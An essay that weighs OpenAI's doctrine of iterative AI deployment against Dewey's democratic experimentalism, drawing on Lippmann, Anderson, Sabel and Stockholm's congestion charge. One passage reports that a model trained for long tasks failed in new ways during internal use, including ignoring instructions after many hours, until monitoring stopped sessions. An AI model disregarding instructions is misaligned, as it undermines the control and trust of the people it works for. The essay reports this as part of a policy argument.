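# Iterative AI Deployment: Democratic Experiment or Technocratic Fait Accompli

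## What iterative deployment is and what developers claim for it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI models to real users and using the lessons of each release to guide later ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done the most to turn this practice into a doctrine, and has defended it in a series of public statements since early 2023. It argues that developers find faults in real use that they miss in the laboratory. It also makes the political argument that gradual release gives people time to adjust to AI and to decide together what they want from it, while mistakes still do little harm.

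The political part can be compared with the ideas of the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) and the democratic experimentalists who followed him. They also thought that societies should learn by trying things out, but they wanted the people affected to have a say in the trials. Whether AI releases meet that standard depends first on what a release is and what developers say it achieves.

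### From research to general use

Engineers train a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. At this stage, only researchers use it. If the results are good, other employees start using it in their own work, often to write code. The developer may then offer it to selected organisations, such as security firms or outside testers, in what is called a restricted release. General release usually comes last, when anyone with an account can use the model in an app and programmers can build it into their own products through a software interface (an API). Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall the model.

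OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. During internal deployment, when staff use a model, the company tests its alignment (whether it does what people intend) and monitors its behaviour. External deployment adds protection against misuse at scale. By this definition, deployment begins when employees get the model, so a company can learn a good deal from deployment before the public can use the model.

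Deployment is iterative when a company releases a sequence of models, each more capable than the last, and uses the lessons of one release to shape the next. Any company that sells a better model every few months meets the first condition. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company also applies what it learns, since most of the lessons, and the changes they lead to, stay within the company.

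### The doctrine in OpenAI's own words

The founding text is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, about three months after it launched ChatGPT. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI means AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The company proposed to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world, and it called this "the best way to carefully steward AGI into existence". OpenAI feared that if the first very powerful AI arrived suddenly, its makers would have to get everything right at the first attempt. If they deployed weaker versions first, they could make their mistakes earlier and on a smaller scale.

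That text contains three claims, and much of what OpenAI has since written about release draws on one or more of them. The safety-learning claim is that developers learn how to make models safe by watching them in real use; OpenAI wrote of "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The adaptation claim is that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, feel its benefits and drawbacks, rearrange the economy and pass regulation. The collective-choice claim is that gradual release lets people decide together what they want from AI while, in OpenAI's words, "the stakes are relatively low".

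Safety learning, adaptation and collective choice are easy to confuse, but they require different things. Safety learning requires attentive engineers and succeeds when models fail less often. Adaptation requires time and succeeds when society copes. But people can adapt to something they never wanted, as households under a new flight path get used to the noise. Collective choice requires people to form a preference together, and that preference must have some effect on what happens next.

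In 2023 OpenAI attached several commitments to the doctrine. It said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the public should have a say in major decisions through consultation. In the short term it planned "experiments for external input"; eventually it hoped the world's institutions would agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI, within which individual users could choose freely. If the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted, the company would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Later that year, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also wanted democratic decisions to set the limits and goals of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

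By 2025, the list of reasons for releasing models had changed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to improve the understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to "put the benefits of AI into people's hands". The first two were already on the list in 2023, while the third replaces collective choice. The document mentions democracy elsewhere, in a passage on social disruption: "Societies will have to find ways of democratically deciding about these trade-offs". It does not present releasing models as the way to do this.

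The same document explains why OpenAI came to prefer releasing systems to withholding them. The company once pictured AGI as a sudden event. On that view, the only useful preparation is to treat today's weak systems with more care than they seem to deserve, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a continuous series, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI later softened the wording about GPT-2. The version quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* said the old view led to caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. In the revised version, safety lessons come from "outsized" caution. thezvi worried about readers who learned from the episode only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding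 exactly why withholding GPT-2 was a mistake.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) limited the claim that society can adapt. The company argued that AI at around the current level of ability should spread everywhere with minimal new regulation, and that if AI is a normal technology, society will have the chance to adjust, as it did to the printing press and the internet. But superintelligence might develop at unprecedented speed. In that case, the company said, the "normal way" of adapting might fail and typical regulation could not be expected to do much, so it proposed working closely with the governments of several countries. This is in tension with the 2023 text, which listed time to put regulation in place among the benefits of gradual release. OpenAI could answer that light rules suit the early stage and heavier ones can follow. But people were supposed to make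 up their minds during the early stage, while the stakes were low, and legislation is one of the main ways they do that.

The strongest commitment to democratic decision-making came in April 2026, when Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI needed to ensure that key decisions about AI go through democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". He treated this as a separate requirement from giving everyone access to AI. Iterative deployment appears under another principle, resilience, by which OpenAI means society's capacity to withstand and recover from the disruptions AI brings. Altman wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it, integrate it and "figure out the best path forward together". The word "together" restores some of the claim that society chooses collectively, but people can only contend with a level of capability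 after somebody has built it. Altman added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

Altman did not explain how the democratic part would work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* called it unclear, given that AI companies were putting millions into lobbying through political action committees. It also pointed out that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power spread among users who have their own AI, and leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore stay at the centre while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. That criticism bears on a recurring problem in these texts with the word "democratised". "Democratised" access means that many people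 can use a model, which does not by itself give them democratic control, the ability to affect which models exist and on what terms. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) moves from control to access in two sentences. It says that democracies will help ensure that people have "real agency to shape the AI future they want", and that the company is therefore committed to making its technology freely and safely accessible. The agenda does go on to name public institutions, supporting federal evaluations of the most capable models and a federal framework that would then override state laws on the same risks.

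Five days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) described deploying systems and learning from their use as the second phase of OpenAI's history, and announced a third, in which the main task is to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, and "not only" the companies building the systems. They wanted an international organisation able to slow frontier development (work on the most capable models) so that safety and resilience could keep pace. Their example of resilience is the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests around it. The car is a good example of adaptation, but the rules came after it was introduced, and nobody had voted on whether to introduce it.

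### The turn of autumn 2026

During the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI shifted its emphasis from learning after release towards providing evidence before it. In August it said in its policy newsletter that it was applying safeguards earlier in training and in internal testing, "not just as we prepare models for public release". It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. The following month, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that voluntary company commitments should develop into widely mandated minimum safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.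 A week later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through feedback on their behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

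On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Brockman. They want to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) describes the scheme in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Under the proposal, society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The proposal does not specify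 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

This is still a step-by-step doctrine, but the decisive step now happens inside the laboratory, when a company continues training or passes a threshold. The public encounters the result later, if at all.

| Text | Safety learning | Adaptation | Collective choice |
|---|---|---|---|
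| OpenAI, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a reason for gradual release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Democratic decisions wanted, but not as a result of release |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | In part: measure effects in practice | Yes for present AI, doubtful for superintelligence | Society sets broad bounds; no link to release |
| Altman, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part: society finds the path "together" |
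| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Yes, as the company's second phase | Yes, with slowing if resilience lags | People and institutions should shape the future; no link to release |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026, as Constantin reported | Evidence of safeguards before each threshold | Limits loosen as human abilities grow | Society decides how far; no procedure |

Other developers follow the practice without necessarily holding the doctrine. Google releases its Gemini models in successive versions, but this does not commit it to any of the three claims. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day as Altman and Brockman's statement. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by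 at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This reasoning resembles the safety-learning claim in that time between steps lets developers fix problems, but it does not depend on the public having the model in the meantime or include any promise that the public will choose anything.

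### The argument in four premises

Put together from OpenAI's texts, the case for iterative deployment runs like this:

1. Nobody can know the effects of an AI system before people use it.
2. Small steps keep errors small and recoverable.
3. Society observes and adapts between steps.
4. What people learn from one step changes the later steps.

Therefore gradual release is the best way to introduce AI.

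There is good evidence for the opening premise. In 2023 OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Two years later it cited AI's effect on jobs as an example of something that had been hard to predict, partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. Pachocki goes further, saying that large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by staff, and that the company's tests before deployment had not caught these failures.

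That episode supports the premise as worded, which refers only to "use", but it does not show that the use has to be public. A few hundred employees can discover that a model ignores instructions after many hours of work. The developers do have a point about the labour market, schools and elections, since no internal trial is large or varied enough to reveal how a model will affect them. The case for releasing to everyone therefore rests mainly on social effects, where the developer is no more expert than anyone else and the people affected have most reason to want a say.

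The case for small steps assumes that AI will keep improving gradually. OpenAI considers the steady growth in models' usefulness an advantage for safety, and if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, its worst failure should be only slightly worse. But progress may not stay gradual. As early as 2023, OpenAI thought that even a slow start might end in a fast final stage, and Pachocki, one of its scientists, expects the next few years to bring capability jumps as large as the recent ones or larger. A small step may also be hard to undo. By the time a technology's effects are clear, habits, business models and investments have grown up around it and may make it hard to change, a problem known as the control dilemma.

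The case for iterative deployment also depends on how long society gets between steps and what it can see. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, says that resilience to fire took millennia to develop and resilience to electricity took decades, while resilience to AI has to develop in a matter of years. It concludes that protective systems must grow alongside the technology. OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* calls for safeguards for children before AI becomes fully embedded in everyday life, so as not to repeat the experience of social media. Both arguments for acting early concede that the interval is short. In November 2025 OpenAI also described the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense". If so, people who form a view of AI by using it are judging chatbots and better search, which are some way behind the systems whose arrival they are supposed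 to be assessing.

The last premise leaves open whose learning changes whose decisions. On safety, OpenAI clearly learned from deployment and changed its own decisions, to its credit. After the failures of the long-task model, it paused access, built new tests from the incidents and changed the training. Before restoring access, it also let users see more of what the model was doing. IT Brief New Zealand reported that users could review a session the monitoring system had stopped and decide whether it should continue. This is the kind of feedback loop the doctrine describes, but it did not require anyone outside the company to take part, and no outsider had the power to start or stop it. In September 2026 OpenAI assured readers that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI was contrasting people with AI agents, and the people it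 meant were its own.

The safety-learning claim can therefore be true while the collective-choice claim is false. The long-task model is nearly a clean example, since the developer learned from real use and the model improved, but the public chose nothing. A legislature might also ban some use of AI after a release that taught engineers nothing, which would be collective choice without safety learning. Even if all four premises hold, they support safety learning and perhaps adaptation. Collective choice requires a further premise, that the people affected can turn what they observe into decisions that bind the developer. OpenAI's texts state this as an aim but don't show that release brings it about. The conclusion also claims that gradual release is the "best" way, but the 2023 text mainly compares it with a sudden transition. Slower development or a long period of restricted release would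 also be gradual.

Release also raises money, a purpose that none of the three claims mentions. In the August newsletter, OpenAI described a "reinforcing flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale creates new lines of business, and the income pays for the computing power and research behind the next models. This is neither hidden nor disreputable, and a company with a billion users has to pay for serving them. But it means each release helps fund the next one, regardless of what the public has concluded in between.

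### Two verdicts

Technocracy is rule by technical experts who settle questions of value as if they were technical. How well a model predicts text is a technical question, and OpenAI's researchers are the right people to measure it. How much more capable than people AI should be allowed to become is a question of value, and measuring perplexity cannot settle it. Altman and Brockman recognise this when they leave the question to society. But if society has no means of deciding, the companies will decide in practice, either by setting a capability threshold or by building AI that passes one.

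Iterative deployment can be seen as a democratic experiment in which people meet AI in stages, judge it from experience and steer what comes next. It can also be seen as a technocratic fait accompli, which developers carry out before the people affected can reject it and which is hard to undo afterwards. The critic Littlejohn puts the second view sarcastically in *Society is Not Software*, asking why a company that wants to make the world's most powerful drug should not "conscript the whole world as lab rats". He acknowledges in the same passage that iterative deployment gives developers much faster feedback than in-house testing or government licensing could.

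## What Dewey and the democratic experimentalists require

In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) argued that political arrangements are experiments, because conditions keep changing and nobody knows what will happen. OpenAI takes a similar view of AI. But Dewey also cared who ran the experiment and who learned from it, and he started by defining who has a claim to take part.

### Who makes up a public

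Dewey explained the state by the consequences of what people do, whereas earlier philosophers had looked for its origin in some cause, such as a herd instinct, a contract or the will of God. An arrangement between two people is private if its effects stay mainly between them. It becomes public when the effects spread to others who took no part and are important enough to need control, even if the two met behind closed doors. One of his examples of a public matter is a conversation between merchants who plan to monopolise a market.

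The public, on this view, "consists of all those who are affected by the indirect consequences of transactions", as long as the effects are serious enough to need systematic attention. A car buyer can refuse the sale, but a neighbour who breathes the exhaust is affected indirectly and has no such choice. Most people are indirectly affected by far more transactions than they take part in. A company can therefore satisfy millions of customers and still give the public good reason to complain.

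Dewey used the blood feud to illustrate how a public forms. Where there were no courts, an injury was a private matter between the person who inflicted it and the person who suffered it. But friends and relatives joined in, and a quarrel could involve whole families for generations. Once people recognised this pattern, they had a common interest in stopping it, and they set up procedures for compensation and settlement. This required them to notice the harm, trace it to its source, and then appoint officials to act for them.

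People may fail at either stage. New inventions change how people deal with one another, and so who is affected by those dealings, while political institutions designed for older conditions stay the same. The new public then remains "inchoate, unorganized", because it cannot use the institutions it has inherited. Dewey judged a state by how well its public had organised itself and how well its officials looked after the public's interests, so a country can hold regular elections and still, by his criteria, serve a new public badly.

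He also noticed that people get used to measures that were "not in any sense inevitable" once somebody has taken them. He was explaining why political customs vary so much between countries, but the remark bears on the adaptation claim, since people can adjust to AI without having chosen it.

### Policies as working hypotheses

In his final chapter Dewey asked people to treat policies as "working hypotheses" instead of fixed programmes. He required them to keep a policy under "constant and well-equipped observation" while it is in force, and to be ready to revise it in the light of what they see. He was arguing against people who call themselves individualists or collectivists and see no need to find out what their policies lead to, because they believe their doctrine already settles what to do about any problem.

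Dewey wanted people to set up trials, mostly outside the laboratory, so that they could learn from them. He did not consider trying things an achievement in itself, since every society does that, often by what he called "fumbling and groping". Simon (2011) explains in *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy* that the nearest thing Dewey had to a large-scale model of politics was the scientific community, in which anyone may challenge an accepted belief and the members agree on a way to test it. Dewey wanted ordinary citizens to take up these habits and did not want to put scientists in charge.

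Dewey gave experts the work of inquiry, which meant discovering the facts and making them known. He did not think their expertise lay in framing or carrying out policy. Citizens did not need the skill to do the research themselves, but they had to be able to judge what its findings meant for their common concerns. In his best-known image for this, the wearer of a shoe can tell better than anyone whether it pinches and where, although a shoemaker may know more about how to mend it. The shoemaker has a little more authority in this image than experts have in the surrounding argument, but the wearer still decides whether the repair has worked.

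Dewey thought that the usual argument for expert rule, that the masses are ignorant and fickle, defeats itself, because people that unruly would never submit to being governed by intellectuals. Experts would have to ally either with big economic interests or with the masses, who would then demand a share in government. He also pointted out that technical skill shows itself best in administration, when somebody has already settled the general policy satisfactorily. For example, a traffic engineer can tell a city how to move more cars once the city has decided that it should.

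Dewey's last argument is that the more experts become a class of their own, the less they know about the needs they are supposed to serve. Even wise and well-meaning experts therefore "cease to be wise" unless ordinary people can speak up. He wrote that people must inform the specialists in ways that "force" them to take account of those needs. Consultation alone does not meet that standard, because a company can read every complaint and still act only on the ones it agrees with.

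### Lippmann's doubt

Dewey was partly answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, author of *The Phantom Public* (1925). Lippmann thought voters could not do what democratic theory required of them. In his view, insiders, who handle a problem every day, understand it and can act on it. Outsiders have their own jobs, read a newspaper for perhaps half an hour a day and cannot judge the merits of most questions, and no amount of education can prepare them for all the questions that come up. He attributed insiders' better judgment to their position, not to their being better people.

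Lippmann left the public a small role. The public could judge from outside whether those in charge were following a settled rule or doing as they pleased. He took loud protest or widespread disobedience as a sign that a rule was not working, though he did not expect the public to know why. If one side in a dispute refused to let anyone investigate its claims, the public had a reason to back the other side. If the people in power kept making things worse, voters could replace them with their opponents.

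Lippmann's democracy is much thinner than Dewey's, but more demanding than it looks. He held that a good rule should provide a way to settle what it means, let people amend it by consent, and require due notice before they do. So even Lippmann, who thought the public incapable of judging policy, wanted powerful people to accept inquiry and their rules to be open to change.

Dewey replied that nobody could know how well the public could judge while secrecy and propaganda kept it uninformed. He added that intelligence depends heavily on the tools and ideas in circulation. A mechanic in the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not, without being cleverer than Newton. If useful knowledge about society circulated as freely, ordinary people could reach better judgements with the abilities they already had. Before a vote, people have to argue and persuade one another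 to form a majority, and in the process they find out what is troubling others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, Lippmann's attack had force for Dewey partly because it used Dewey's own strategy of arguing that inherited ideas had fallen behind the modern world. Dewey's reply deals well with secrecy but less well with people's lack of time, since publishing more facts does not give anyone more hours to read them. Probably the best a Deweyan can do is let most people take part through others who have the time, such as unions, journalists, patients' groups and elected representatives. This is acceptable if people can choose and remove those who represent them.

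### How democracies learn

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made Dewey's view more precise in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006). She compared three models of how a democracy might find good answers to its problems.

One is the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.648. With 101 voters, the probability is about 0.98. But the theorem assumes that voters make up their minds independently, so discussion is a danger in this model, because people who talk to one another may all make the same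 mistake. The model also leaves out the different things that different people know.

Lu Hong and Scott Page's "diversity trumps ability" theorem does better on that point. Under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers picked at random outperforms a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. But both theorems cover only how the group reaches its answer, not what happens if the answer turns out badly.

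Anderson preferred Dewey's model because it explains three features of democracy together. Citizens are diverse, and since a policy affects people in different ways, each has evidence that others lack. They discuss the policy before they vote, which brings the evidence together. Then elections, protests and a free press show whether the policy worked, and the community can reconsider it. Her case study was community forestry in South Asia, where village groups manage shared woodland. The groups were local and could learn from experience, but many of them shut women out of their decisions, although women gathered much of the firewood and knew what the rules meant in practice. Those groups managed their forests worse as a result.

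Anderson's argument treats democracy as a way of finding things out, which many theorists dislike. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey Have an Epistemic Argument for Democracy?*, describes a broad coalition of sceptics, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls who want to keep truth and politics apart, and egalitarians who value fair procedures. Their objection limits what Anderson's argument can prove, but it hardly helps a technocrat. If people are entitled to an equal say whether or not it improves the decision, knowing more does not entitle experts to dismiss them.

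### From a philosophy to a procedure

For most of the twentieth century it was hard to say what a Deweyan government would look like. Simon finds Dewey's arguments "vague about policies and institutions" and lists the questions they leave open. If every rule is open to revision, how does anyone plan ahead? If local groups are free to act independently, who coordinates a large country? How do people with different interests accomplish anything by talking?

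Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, argued that American life had become too varied and changeable for Congress or a federal agency to write detailed rules that would fit most cases. But they also thought that leaving everything to the states or the market would mean that people in one place never learned from mistakes made elsewhere. They proposed letting local bodies try their own solutions, on the condition that they share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Agencies would use this information to set national standards based on the best results so far, and would raise the standards as results improved. Courts would check whether the agencies were actually collecting and spreading the lessons.

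Dorf and Sabel saw the beginnings of such a system in Chicago's community policing, child protection, environmental regulation, military procurement and nuclear power plant safety. Nuclear operators have strong reasons to learn from one another's near misses, but that does not mean the people living near the plants take part.

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin later described the approach as a cycle in their work on the European Union. *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) sets out the same cycle for American law. River cleanup can serve as an example.

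1. The centre and the local bodies agree on a broad goal, such as good water quality, after consulting other people with a stake in it. They also choose provisional measures of success, perhaps fish numbers and nitrate levels.
2. Each local body decides how to pursue the goal. One pays farmers to leave strips of land unploughed along the banks, and another tightens the permits for factories.
3. All of them report their results regularly, and their peers compare them. A body that is falling behind has to explain itself, show that it has considered the alternatives and either make progress or adjust its plans in a plausible way.
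4. The participants use the comparison to revise the goal, the measures and the procedure itself. If the fish have returned but swimmers still fall ill, they may decide that they have been measuring the wrong thing.

Then the cycle starts again. In Sabel and Zeitlin's version, the people who set the original goals also revise them, joined by any newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable. The centre may also need a threat it can use, such as a rigid rule that nobody wants, so that participants report honestly.

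The last step sets this apart from ordinary good management, because the participants can change the purpose of the exercise as well as the means. Dorf and Sabel make a similar point about constitutional rights. They would let public bodies experiment with ways of putting a right into practice, but accept that such experiments will eventually change how people understand the right itself.

Stability comes from what Sabel and Simon call a rolling rule regime. A rule applies to everyone, but people may depart from it when following it would defeat its purpose. They must do so openly, which triggers a review, and if the reviewers agree, the rule changes for everyone. Participants also trace accidents and near misses beyond the person who made the last mistake to flaws in the system's design. Both practices spread from industry, with the Toyota production system and the US Navy's nuclear submarine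 programme among the most influential examples. A private company can therefore carry out much of the experimentalist programme without consulting the public.

### Other kinds of trial and error

Several better-known doctrines also recommend small steps, and it is easy to confuse them with democratic experimentalism.

Karl Popper argued in the 1940s for "piecemeal social engineering". He thought governments should tackle particular evils one at a time, compare the results with what they expected, and avoid redesigning society as a whole, because nobody can trace the causes of success or failure when everything changes at once. His method is close to Dewey's, but Popper's engineer works out how to achieve aims that come from elsewhere. Popper valued criticism and wanted voters to be able to dismiss a bad government peacefully, but his method does not require the people affected by a reform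 to help design it.

Charles Lindblom's "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) describes how officials actually work. They compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, pick one that the interested parties can agree on, and return to the problem later. Lindblom defended this as sensible because mistakes stay small and competing interests watch one another. But learning is largely a by-product, because no one has to define success beforehand or compare results across places, and a group with no organisation to speak for it may go unnoticed for years.

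In a market, firms launch products and customers choose whether to buy them. This is fast and cheap, and it requires no joint deliberation. But a sale reflects only the views of the buyer and the seller, while a public in Dewey's sense consists of the other people the sale affects. Customers can also choose only among the products on offer. Sabel and Simon observe that bureaucracies confine joint deliberation about whether a practice should change to the top, and that markets have no place for it at all. In *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, they contrast their approach with policies that borrow market methods and minimize officials' discretion. Releasing a commercial product in steps starts as market trial and error, though a company may add other elements to it.

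The political scientist Christopher Ansell, with Martin Bartenberger, distinguishes three kinds of experiment. In a controlled experiment, the organisers change one thing and hold the rest steady so they can tell what caused the result. Darwinian experimentation produces many variants and keeps those that do well, as markets do. Generative experimentation improves one promising design through repeated trials. The experimentalist cycle combines the Darwinian and generative kinds, since local bodies try different things and then refine a shared approach. A series of AI models, each corrected in light of the last, is mostly generative.

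None of these labels settles who is in charge. A dictator could run a well-controlled experiment on a whole city. Ethical standards, such as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with technology, address this kind of problem. Democratic experimentalism adds the political requirement that the people affected have some power over the trial.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

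Stockholm's 2006 trial of a charge on driving into the city centre shows what such power can look like. The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July. On weekdays drivers paid between 10 and 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, up to a daily maximum of 60. Before the trial, the organisers set a target of cutting traffic across the ring by 10 to 15 per cent at the busiest times.

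Extra buses had started running in August 2005, more than four months before the charge, so analysts could see what better public transport did by itself. The buses took very few cars off the road. When the charge began, traffic across the ring fell by about 22 per cent compared with a year earlier. At the end of July the city stopped charging, and most of the traffic came back. Because traffic fell when the charge began and rose when it ended, it was hard to argue that something else had caused the drop.

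On 17 September, while the charge was still suspended, the city held a referendum, and about 53 per cent of those who chose a side voted to bring it back. The centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won the national election the same day. They reintroduced it in August 2007 but changed its purpose, directing the revenue to roads.

Before the trial, more people in the region thought it a bad decision than a good one, but by the spring of 2006 a small majority approved of it. They may have learned that the charge worked, or they may have simply got used to it. Switching it off makes the second possibility a little less of a problem, because by the September vote people had also had several weeks to get used to life without the charge.

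The trial was less democratic at the start. Before the 2002 election, the leader of Stockholm's Social Democrats had promised not to introduce a charge during the next term. The party changed course after the election in exchange for the Greens' support for the Social Democratic national government. An elected council and the national parliament approved the trial, but few people had asked for it.

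The referendum also excluded suburban commuters, who paid the charge too. More than a dozen neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, in which about 60 per cent of voters opposed the charge. Combining these with the city's votes gives a narrow majority against it. Dewey's definition includes the commuters in the public because the decision seriously affected them, but it gives no way to determine how much their votes should count against those of people who live with the traffic all day.

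### Framing, observing and revising

These arguments yield three tests of whether a trial belongs to the public it affects. First, the public must be able to help frame the trial, with a say in its purpose, its limits and what will count as success. This test draws on Dewey's remark that administrators rely on somebody having already framed the policy well, and on the joint goal-setting that begins the experimentalist cycle. Second, the public must be able to observe the results, since it cannot judge the trial without facts. Third, it must be able to revise the trial, because a policy that nobody can reject is a programme rather than a hypothesis.

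Readers can interpret the tests so loosely that any company with a feedback form would pass them, or so strictly that no government has ever passed them.

| Test | Too loose | Reasonable | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | People may comment on a finished plan | Before the trial starts, the people affected, or representatives they can replace, help decide its aims, limits and measures of success | Everyone affected agrees to every detail |
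| Observing | The organiser publishes the results it likes | People independent of the organiser can get the evidence, including evidence of harm to non-users, and publish what they find | Everyone can see everything, including trade secrets and dangerous technical details |
| Revising | The organiser promises to listen | A public body or procedure can make the organiser change course or stop, while it still makes a difference | Any single objector can stop the trial |

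On the reasonable reading, the Stockholm trial meets the requirement for observing. It also meets the requirement for revising for city residents, but does less well for commuters. It meets the requirement for framing because elected bodies approved the trial, but only barely, because one of the parties had promised the opposite.

The amount of participation required should depend on what is at stake. Dewey distinguished private from public matters by the extent and importance of their consequences, and the same considerations can determine how demanding each test should be. Ordinary consumer law is enough for a small update to a spelling checker. A change that could put many people out of work, or that will be very hard to undo, calls for a real decision by people accountable to the public. A legislature could set conditions in advance, a regulator could enforce them, and the public could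 review the arrangement at intervals, without a vote on every release.

The tests also depend on one another. If the organisers alone choose what to measure, outsiders may have full access to the data and still find nothing in it about the harm that worries them. User feedback has this weakness even when a company takes it seriously, because it comes only from people who use the product. The power to revise is of little use if the evidence arrives years after everyone has reorganised their lives around the change. Stockholm could turn its charge off overnight, and drivers could go back to their old habits the next morning, but few technologies can be reversed so easily.

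### Does the standard ask people to share a philosophy?

The philosopher Robert Talisse argued against Dewey's conception of democracy in "A Farewell to Deweyan Democracy" (2011). For Dewey, democracy was a way of life that should extend to families, schools and workplaces, and its purpose was growth, which he wrote "is the only moral 'end'" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Talisse argued that reasonable people in a free society will keep disagreeing about the best way to live, however long they discuss it. Some put obedience to God, or loyalty to a tradition, above growth. If the state arranges its institutions to promote Dewey's ideal, it imposes one contested philosophy on citizens who have good reasons to reject it, which democrats should not want, especially those who emphasize diversity.

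Defenders can reply that Dewey's ideal is deliberately open. He wanted people to find their own way without having doctrines or social roles imposed on them, and he expected them to revise their standards as they went. But openness to revision is itself a value that some people do not share, so this reply only partly answers the objection. Other pragmatists have taken the problem seriously enough to look for firmer foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cheryl Misak, for instance, turns to Charles Peirce's account of what it takes to hold a belief at all.

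The three tests rest on the principle that people who bear serious consequences of other people's dealings have a claim to some control over them. This principle is narrower than the ideal of growth and doesn't depend on it. A monk who doesn't care about self-development can still object if a factory poisons the monastery's well. The principle is still a moral one, and a strict libertarian may think that property rights and contracts already give people all the control they are owed. But people can agree on it far more easily than on a complete philosophy of life, and they can accept it without enjoying political participation.

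### Does experimentalism lead back to the experts?

A more practical and long-standing worry is that experimentalist government tends to end up in the hands of professionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics as different as Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse saw pragmatism as a philosophy of liberal technocrats, good at finding flexible means to accepted goals but poor at questioning the goals. Tushnet (2012), in *Reflections on Democratic Experimentalism in the Progressive Tradition*, traces democratic experimentalism back to the Progressive era's ideal of an administrative state guided by expert judgement, though it arose in response to the rigidity of the state that ideal produced.

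The cycle itself gives some grounds for the worry. Its "local units" are often agencies, school districts or regulated firms. Professionals write the reports, and other professionals review them. The measures of success may be so technical that an outsider cannot tell whether they capture anything that matters. Much of the European experimentalism that Sabel and Zeitlin studied took place among national officials and regulators, who may have learned a great deal from one another while few voters knew they existed.

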